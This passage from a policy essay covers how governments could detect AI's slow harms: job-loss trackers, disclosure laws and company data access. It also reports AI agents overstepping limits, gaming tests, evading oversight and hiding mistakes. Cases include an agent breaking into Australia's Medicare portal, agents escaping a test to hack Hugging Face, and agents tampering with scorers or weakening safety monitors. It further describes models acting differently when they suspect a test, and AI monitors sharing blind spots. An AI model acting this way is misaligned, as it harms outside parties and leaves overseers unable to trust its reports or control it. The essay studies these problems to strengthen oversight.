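Ben Hyman, who helped build the tracker, told Route Fifty that its findings were "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response". This caution is reasonable because the data are uncertain, but it means somebody has to decide each month whether the signal is strong enough to act on. The tracker has not yet shown a statewide surge in claims, so nobody has had to make that decision under pressure.

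The governor's May 2026 executive order, which called for the tracker, mostly requests more information and advice. According to National Law Review's *California Lays the Groundwork for More Sweeping AI Workforce Regulation* (2026), state agencies had 90 days to review research on early signs of disruption, and 180 days to recommend changes to severance policy and to the law on layoff notices. They also had to plan how to enrol more people in existing programmes, such as one that supports workers whose hours are cut. These steps could lead to a trigger, but none of them releases support when claims rise.

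Some help starts automatically. Californians who qualify for unemployment insurance can claim it whether or not AI took their job. US law also provides extra weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment passes certain levels. But those levels are based on overall unemployment, so a slump in jobs for programmers and junior analysts might never trigger the extra weeks.

### New laws that require disclosure

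Most of the recent laws and bills on AI layoffs would give governments better information. In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 951, which will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will then publish a quarterly summary of these layoffs.

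Under the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, the Department of Labor would receive reports of layoffs linked to AI from both companies and federal agencies. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters describe the data as a basis for later legislation. None of the state laws or federal bills that Giella describes would trigger funding for support when AI job losses reach a set level.

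Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues for helping workers now, even though the speed and scale of job losses are uncertain. A government doesn't need a trigger for measures that are useful however AI affects jobs, such as better job-search support. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted and adaptive policy over sweeping intervention, since AI's effects will be uneven. Governments need some way to decide when to change an adaptive policy, and a trigger is one option.

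### Choosing an indicator for AI job losses

New York's experience shows how much a trigger depends on its indicator. In 2025, the state began asking employers whether AI was behind a mass layoff. Giella reports that about a year later, no notice had cited AI. Yet the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 for which AI was given as a reason, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. A trigger based on New York's notices would never have gone off, while one based on Challenger's count might have gone off early in the year.

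Both sources depend on the reasons that employers give, so neither measures what AI has done. Tying money to those reasons would make them less reliable. Companies would name another reason if naming AI meant paying a levy, and some would name AI too readily if that brought extra benefits for their former staff. Challenger's figures also fluctuate, with AI returning as a major reason in November after three quiet months. A trigger based on a single month's figures could switch support on and off repeatedly.

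Unemployment claims are harder for an employer to manipulate, and a trigger based on them could copy the two steps used in Bangladesh. The levels here are only illustrative. If claims from highly exposed jobs in a region stayed 10 per cent above the previous year's for two months, the state could contact claimants, reserve training places and check whether payroll records showed the same pattern. If claims stayed 20 per cent higher for three months and the payroll records matched, it could pay each new claimant an extra $1,000 for the next three months, then stop unless the indicators were still high.

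If such a trigger covered the whole state and went off by mistake, it would cost about $150 million, because roughly 50,000 people in highly exposed jobs file claims each month. That money would still go to people who had recently lost their jobs, so, as in Bangladesh, much of it would not be wasted.

The trigger would not help graduates whom firms never hired. A separate trigger could use payroll records for workers aged 22 to 25 and release help for first-time job seekers. Beforehand, the state would have to set aside the money and find a way to reach them, since they would not be on its list of claimants.

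Legislators would probably disagree about the levels, with employers arguing for high ones and unions for low ones. Agreement might still be easier before a crisis, when nobody knows which industries will pay or which workers will need help, and when delay would do less harm. AI could help test proposed levels against decades of past data, to show how often each would have been reached and how many real slumps it would have missed. Those tests would be less informative about AI job losses that don't resemble any earlier slump.

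For some harms, such as people's loss of influence over the economy, no number is good enough to trigger a response. A former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposes a different approach for AI dangers in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). A council of officials and AI company experts would assess the warning signs every week and report to one senior White House official, who would be responsible for deciding what to do and could order tests or an emergency response.

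The proposal is mainly about sudden dangers such as cyberattacks, but a similar arrangement, with less frequent meetings, could be used for slow harms. A government could require a named minister to answer each serious warning within 30 days, either with a plan or with published reasons for waiting. This rule would not have been enough to prevent the famine in Somalia, because a minister in a donor country could have cited anti-terrorism law as a reason for not acting. But it would have put that obstacle on record months beforehand, when there was still time to change the law or grant an exemption.

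## Who holds the data and runs the monitors

A minister who has to answer a warning within 30 days needs evidence, and AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI. They know what people use their models for, how quickly the models are improving and which ones have misbehaved. Correcting AI harms therefore depends on companies that may be responsible for them. These companies can delay releasing the evidence, publish only part of it or stop collecting it, all without saying anything false. This would be a problem even if the AI tools that process the evidence never made a mistake.

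California's tracker depends only partly on AI companies. It uses the state's unemployment claims, which no AI company can withhold, but the California Policy Lab sorts those claims with exposure scores that draw on OpenAI's research and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude.

If both companies stopped cooperating, the lab could keep publishing claims every month with its existing scores, but the scores would slowly go out of date. Other researchers could redo the OpenAI score, which needs only a list of tasks, some human raters and a language model. Only Anthropic can update the usage score. Regular updates can follow changes in what Claude can do, which Hyman and colleagues count as a strength of that score, so it suits a changing technology better than the OpenAI score does.

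### How Anthropic builds its Economic Index

The usage score comes from the Anthropic Economic Index. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the first version. They used Claude to match each of one million Claude conversations to one of the nearly 20,000 work tasks that the US Department of Labor lists. Comparing a conversation with every task at once was impractical, so the researchers arranged the tasks in a tree, and Claude chose progressively narrower branches until it reached a single task. To protect users' privacy, the published results include only tasks that came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

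These choices affect what the index can show. A task that came up in 14 conversations counts as unused. The first version also left out business customers, which would usually include a firm that automates its customer service. California's tracker relies on that version, but the lab also tried the newer one and got the same statewide result. A match also doesn't show who was asking, since questions about nutrition come from people who want to lose weight as well as from dietitians.

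Outsiders can check much of this. Anthropic publishes the dataset and the instructions it gave Claude, so other researchers can redo the arithmetic, dispute the categories and try the same instructions on their own conversations. But only Anthropic can check its index against the underlying conversations, whereas anyone who doubts how a model sorted Reddit posts can read some of the posts. Anthropic had people check some of the matching, but readers have to trust its account of how that went. An outside auditor bound by confidentiality could estimate the share of wrong matches to within about 5 percentage points by reading only 400 randomly chosen conversations.

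Anthropic also decides what to measure and when to publish. In January, Anthropic (2026) began asking Claude about the transcripts to produce added measures, such as how complex each task was and how well Claude did it. In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling. The changes make the index more informative, but harder to compare with earlier editions. In mid-November, Anthropic's public dashboard had last been updated on 26 June, according to the date it displayed, while California had already published its claims for October.

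The June edition also included a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those who delegated the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, a result favourable to Anthropic, which sells Claude. It may be true, but Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five recent sessions, so the survey could not have included a copy editor who lost work to AI and had no further use for a chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative. About 30 per cent of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US workers. Anthropic also reported that early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs, which is much less favourable to the company.

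### Voluntary sharing in Britain, legal access in Europe

A government could ask the companies for more than they publish. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) contains a joint statement, issued with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft when the institute opened in June. The companies committed to "close collaboration" and to partnerships that share insights about AI use across the UK economy, partly by building on what they already publish. The government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June and to use its own survey and administrative data for research.

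The statement does not specify a dataset, a delivery date or a penalty for a company that delivers nothing. A company could arguably meet its commitment by sending civil servants reports that anyone can download. The working group will have achieved something if the institute obtains figures that the companies had not planned to release, such as how many British firms use AI agents for work that junior staff used to do.

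Firms that use AI have made a slightly firmer promise than the firms that sell it. More than 20 companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, signed the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), which commits them to sharing aggregated data on how they have adopted AI, though they still choose what to include. Their data would be useful even if AI companies shared everything, because an AI company cannot see what a firm does with a competitor's model or whether the firm then hired fewer people.

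Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) want the law to require AI companies to give researchers access to usage data. Their paper, *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, reports on a workshop of economists, civil servants and civil society groups in Brussels. Evidence on AI adoption in Europe comes from people and businesses describing their own use. Only AI providers can collect more reliable data, and Goodger and Wierzbicka argue that these companies benefit when everyone assumes that AI at work is inevitable. They also want an EU counterpart to the British institute, with live dashboards.

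A company that sells AI has reasons both to exaggerate how much AI is used and to play down its harms. The company gains when customers believe that all their competitors use AI, but loses when voters believe that AI is destroying jobs. An outsider therefore can't correct the company's published figures by assuming that the true ones are always higher, or always lower.

Legal access to AI companies' data would help mostly with one of the four priorities the workshop's participants chose, AI exposure and adoption by occupation. The other three are vacancies for junior jobs, changes in how firms are organised, and the share of national income that goes to workers. Researchers can get much of the data for those from job advertisements, employers and national accounts.

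### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

AI companies can give deeper access than the UK statement promises. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent August to October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and time with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

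Evidence that narrowed that range would help a government decide how urgently it has to act on slow harms. For example, a harm that would have doubled every year might instead speed up in step with AI progress, though this is a strong simplification. Over a correction delay of 36 months, it would then grow about 15-fold at 1.3 times the old pace, 64-fold at twice the pace and 512-fold at three times.

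The public cannot see most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

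METR's access still revealed something outsiders would not otherwise have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

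METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold, measured the indicator and judged whether the indicator had reached it. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The reason it gave was its expectations of future models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

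A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, that commercial secrecy may justify not publishing something but does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The distinction between publishing and sharing in confidence seems right, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

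### Ninety-two days in the Medicare case

Unlike METR, Australia's government did not know there was anything to ask about. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

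This was an accident and not a structural harm, but documents tabled in parliament make it possible to see where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Period in 2026 | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
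| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, possibly earlier, so the 54 days it took to find the breach may be slightly too high a figure, and the 29 days it took to report it slightly too low. OpenAI found the breach while looking back through billions of test and training runs, which partly excuses the delay in finding it, but the delay in reporting it is harder to excuse. OpenAI then emailed its report to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours.

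Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government had announced the breach by 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

### Deadlines, evaluators and independent statistics

Some US states now set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents, including the two covered in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

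If OpenAI had been required to report to Australia within 15 days of recording the breach internally, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did. A 72-hour limit would have saved 26 days. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before the internal record, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. It is also unclear whether either state's law would cover a breach like this one, in which the agent apparently took no patient records, and a report to California officials would not necessarily reach the Australian government.

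Britain's rules on reporting AI incidents were unclear even to the people who oversee them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

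A more basic limitation of deadlines is that they apply to incidents, and structural harm can occur without one. When a firm gradually stops hiring graduates, neither the firm nor the company that sold it the AI has had an incident.

Government evaluators inside AI companies could look for trends as well as incidents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place them there, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer. They could presumably see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Anthropic was also free to turn down METR's requests, and a law could stop companies from doing that. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the public would still have to trust the evaluators' conclusions, perhaps with less explanation than METR was able to give. The evaluators could see how capable the models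 are, but they would not see effects outside the AI companies, such as accountancy firms cancelling their graduate schemes.

A government can count unemployment claims, payroll jobs and vacancies without an AI company's permission. It can also survey people about their AI use, as Danish researchers have done with workers and ChatGPT. Hyman and colleagues cite a Danish study of administrative records, which found that firms did not significantly change their employment after adopting AI. The Stanford researchers could not make a similar comparison with American payroll data.

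The drawback is that surveys give little detail about small occupations. A survey of 10,000 workers would include only about 50 people from an occupation that employs one worker in 200. If half of the 50 said that they used AI, the true share could be anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent. Estimating the share to within 3 points would take about 200,000 respondents. Anthropic can examine a million conversations at little cost, so giving up company data altogether would make it harder to notice changes in small occupations.

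Governments can use surveys and company figures together. A survey could measure AI use in the 20 or 30 largest occupations, where the samples are big enough. If a company's figures match the survey there, they deserve more trust for the small occupations that the survey cannot cover. If they differ, the government can ask the company why. The survey is also a fallback if the company stops publishing its figures.

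### The companies' case

Much of the evidence exists because companies volunteered it. No law required Anthropic to publish an index of how people use Claude, and some of what it publishes does not help its sales. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring while its use of AI agents has grown rapidly. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 of its customers, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Their accounts fit the gap in young people's employment in the payroll records, and these employers could also explain why they were hiring less. Anthropic also surveys users monthly, which it hopes will reveal changes before they appear in labour statistics.

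Privacy is also a constraint. More than a third of conversations with Claude on weekdays, and almost half at weekends, are personal, including requests for emotional support and medical advice, according to Anthropic's June figures. Removing names would not be enough to protect users, because someone who describes their illness, job and town may be easy to identify. Rules such as the 15-conversation minimum hide some rare uses, but they also stop a researcher from finding the one user in a small occupation who asked about something embarrassing. A law that gave researchers access would need similar protections. It could, for example, let them run their own analysis on the company's computers and take away only totals.

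The security argument for withholding evidence is strongest for METR's. If the redacted pages would show other developers how to speed up their research, publishing them could shorten the time governments have to respond. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was right not to publish a weakness in a government website before anyone had fixed it, but for the same security reason it should have told the government quickly.

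Companies that give outsiders access can also end up worse off than those that don't. Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access", and received critical headlines, letters from a parliamentary committee and calls for a subpoena. A competitor that had given no access would have avoided all of this. If openness brings only trouble, fewer companies will volunteer, and companies may also stop measuring what they would rather not disclose. This is a fair objection to punishing voluntary disclosure, but it also supports legally requiring every large developer to disclose, since a company could then no longer gain by staying quiet.

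### Governments as owners

Companies don't control data that a government collects itself, but governments sometimes need correcting too. Kulveit and colleagues, whose account of gradual disempowerment is in the first section, argue that a state could use the same kind of monitoring to detect protest early and prevent it. Protest is one way people correct a government, and it matters most when the official figures look good, as they might in a growing economy where most people are losing influence.

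Suppose a ministry monitors unemployment claims and social media, and sees that anger about graduate jobs is rising in one city. It could pay for training places there. It could also refuse permission for a march and shut down the group chats in which people are planning it, which would be cheaper and work sooner. Either response would probably reduce the number of angry posts. A government that judged its success by that number would count the second response as a correction, even though the graduates would still be out of work and would have lost a way to protest.

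A ministry deciding how many training places a city needs has to know how many people there are out of work, but not who is organising a march. The law could therefore require a minimum group size, as Anthropic does in its index, and keep the monitor in a statistical office that may not pass individual records to the police. These limits would help, but the police could still use totals for one city to decide where to go, and a government that intends to suppress protest may ignore or change the law.

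Publishing the results is probably better protection, because unions, journalists and opposition parties then learn of a problem at the same time as ministers. California lets anyone download the data behind its tracker. The UK's institute, which belongs partly to the Treasury, plans to publish only "selected analysis", so ministers could in principle hold back a forecast of job losses until after an election. In Australia, the documents on the Medicare breach show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The documents came out in late November because a senator had asked for them.

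Public bodies are not always independent of the companies either. Onwurah's letter also raised the case of Matt Clifford, chair of ARIA, a British agency whose funding includes AI research. Clifford had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic.

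Many statistical offices publish unemployment figures on dates fixed months in advance, which makes it harder for ministers to delay bad news. The same rule could apply to the findings of a government's AI monitors and to any usage data that the law required companies to provide.

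## Errors shared by the monitor and the monitored

Even when companies share complete and honest data, people can be misled if the AI that reads it has the same fault as the AI it checks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If training had taught the model to treat any freed space as success, a second copy checking the log might well have approved the deletion.

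A shared error is a mistake that two systems both make because of a common cause, such as the same training data. The risk is practical because developers now commonly have one language model review what another does, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

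### Two monitors with a common weakness

Suppose two monitors check the same 1,000 faults and each misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches 90 of the 100 faults the first misses, so both miss only 10.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses have a common cause. Both monitors miss those 50 faults. Each also misses another 50 of the remaining 950, and about 3 faults fall in both sets by chance (50 × 50 / 950). In total, both monitors miss about 53 of the 1,000 faults, or 5.3 per cent.

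| Number of monitors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half of each one's misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

In general, if each monitor misses a share m of all faults, and a common cause makes both miss the same share c, the two together miss c + (m − c)² / (1 − c). Adding monitors shrinks the second term but does not change c. If a shared weakness hides 5 per cent of faults, ten monitors would still miss that 5 per cent, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

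### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models make many of the same mistakes. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since including many weaker models can also make a vote less accurate.

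At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the votes did not show which one. A monitoring system could avoid this problem by raising an alarm whenever any model flags a record, but it would then raise more false alarms. If each of 15 models wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless records, independently of the others, the system would raise false alarms on 26 per cent of those records.

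*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting. On 568 questions, the correlations between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters make errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if the correlation is 0.2. The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from a 2014 publication. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

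The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, and so did models that were individually more accurate. The measure excludes questions that either model got right, so the accurate models did not score higher merely because they were right more often.

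Some pairs of models share far fewer mistakes than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), each model answered hard science questions five times, and the researchers compared every answer from one model in a pair with every answer from the other. For four example pairs, the score for shared wrong answers ranged from 0.465 down to 0.021. Measuring this overlap before choosing a second monitor could therefore help a lot. However, none of these studies tested models as monitors, and models that share mistakes about law or science may not share them about an agent's misconduct.

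### Leniency towards similar work

A monitor can also overrate work that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models ranked their own and other models' answers to medical questions. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with outside models' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside models did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements. Models overrated answers from other models in their own family by about as much. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

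In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a common list. When the models did not know who had made each selection, they showed no preference for their own. When the researchers added labels, the models scored selections labelled as their own higher and those labelled as another model's lower, even if the labels were false.

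The two results are compatible if models mostly favour a familiar style of writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found that both the style of a response and the later stages of a judge's training affect the bias. A company could therefore reduce its monitor's bias by supplying only a list of an agent's actions, without the agent's own account. But the monitor would then be less well informed, because that account may contain the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

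### Models that suspect a test

Developers test models for faults before release, but the results can mislead them if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

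A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains how Anthropic tried to measure whether Mythos 5.2 did act on it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge scored the result. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The figure also depends on an AI judge, which could have blind spots of its own.

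Models can behave worse when they suspect a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking a model what it considers harmful is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

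Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might have removed the fault, or the newer models might have recognised the test. Anyone deciding whether to rely on these models needs to know which explanation is right, but cannot tell from the test scores alone.

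### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic judged that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The nonprofit METR reviewed this claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

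METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic recognises part of the problem. It lists as a limitation the possibility that models suspect tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This is worth doing because Claude may well notice a gap in the argument that people have missed. But if Claude had a serious hidden fault, its approval would be very weak evidence that the assessment was sound.

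METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve. Taylor and colleagues at AISI report that many properties that make models easy to monitor are already weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's collection of cases up to early 2026, no agent had effectively disabled a monitor, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

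### Harm from AI that works as intended

The worry about shared errors is strongest when the AI is misaligned, but many structural harms do not require misalignment. A firm may stop hiring junior analysts because its AI does their work well. Nothing is wrong with the model, so a second copy used as a monitor has no fault to overlook, and it can count unemployment claims as accurately as it counts anything else. If a few companies came to control most of an economy by selling excellent models, an AI given the data could also report their market shares correctly.

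| Harm | Where the problem lies | Chance that a similar AI monitor overlooks it (a rough judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat or hide mistakes | In the model | High |
| Chatbots reinforce users' false beliefs | In the model and how people use it | Moderate |
| Firms hire fewer graduates | In firms' choices | Low |
| A few companies gain most of the economic power | In markets and law | Low, if the data are available |

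An AI monitor might miss some cases in which chatbots reinforce false beliefs. Developers train models partly on what users like, and many users like agreement. A monitor trained the same way might read a conversation in which a chatbot encourages someone's delusion and rate it as warm and helpful. To catch these errors, people would have to read some of the conversations themselves or ask the user's family.

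AI can make ordinary mistakes about job losses too. If language models overestimate what language models can do, they will give some occupations exposure scores that are too high. Researchers can usually find such mistakes by comparing the results with other measures, as the Stanford team did with its payroll data, because the mistakes aren't deliberately hidden.

However, it is not always easy to tell sound AI from faulty AI. A misaligned model that tended to resist limits on AI might also understate AI's effects on jobs, since a government could respond to job losses by limiting AI. Using AI to monitor jobs is therefore safest for narrow tasks whose results people can check, such as sorting job titles. It is riskier to ask a model whether job losses are serious enough to justify limiting AI, because the answer depends on judgement and a bias would be hard to see.

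### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Even where the AI is at fault, the same fault can be more common in some models than in others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal reports that the company ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

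The rates also vary within one company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 per cent. Such large differences suggest that developers can reduce cheating in language models.

Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 21 of 22 models cheated at least once on a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks, and that 37.1 per cent of all apparent successes involved cheating. Instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent at best, but made four models cheat more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar result from AISI's cybersecurity tests. A model that almost never cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios might therefore cheat under more pressure, or might have recognised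 the scenarios as tests.

A low cheating rate also doesn't make a model a good monitor, because a model that rarely cheats may not recognise cheating by others. Testing this would require giving the models transcripts of agents at work and counting how many instances of cheating each one caught.

### Choosing a different second monitor

Buying the second monitor from another developer should help, because models from the same developer share more errors, but the buyer still needs to measure how often the two models miss the same cases. GPT-4o and Claude come from different companies, yet their forecasting errors had the highest correlation of the three model pairs in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Järviniemi and colleagues also found Mythos 5's problems in other companies' models, though less prominently.

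Adding a simpler monitor to an advanced one may be more useful than adding a second advanced one. Suppose an advanced model misses 10 per cent of faults and a basic program misses 30 per cent, but their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss 3 per cent (0.1 × 0.3), compared with 5.3 per cent for the two advanced monitors with a common weakness.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched 481 million transcripts after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A basic scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, about 2 per cent of the total. Ordinary software can look for web addresses without any bias towards excusing Claude's behaviour.

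Claude never saw the transcripts that the first scan passed over, though, so the search found a case only if both steps caught it. If each step missed 10 per cent of the cases that reached it, the search would find only 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). Two monitors with the same miss rate would find 99 per cent if both read everything, either could raise an alarm, and their misses were independent. But Claude would then have had to read all 481 million transcripts, at roughly 50 times the cost.

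Fallbacks that use no AI, such as worker surveys or samples of complaints that officials read themselves, avoid the common cause of error. People have blind spots too, but theirs are less likely to match the AI's. These measures are expensive, so they work best as a regular check on a few important results from the AI monitors.

### Planting known cases

People can also learn what a monitor misses by testing it on cases with known answers. If they hide 100 examples of misconduct among ordinary records and the monitor finds 90, it misses about 10 per cent of such cases, with a plausible range of 5 to 18 per cent. The California researchers ran a similar check when they looked for six announced layoffs in their unemployment claims data. To test a monitor for slow changes in hiring, a statistical office could copy its payroll records, gradually remove the records of 5 per cent of young workers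 in one region across two years of data, and measure how long the monitor takes to detect the decline.

AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its review tool found. That removes false alarms but, as NIST acknowledges, cannot show how many cases the tool missed.

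Anthropic's experience shows that known incidents are useful for checking a search, but that a handful of them can prove little. Its first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The larger search described above then found all four and nothing else as serious. This result is encouraging but limited evidence, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of finding all four. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble an incident nobody has found.

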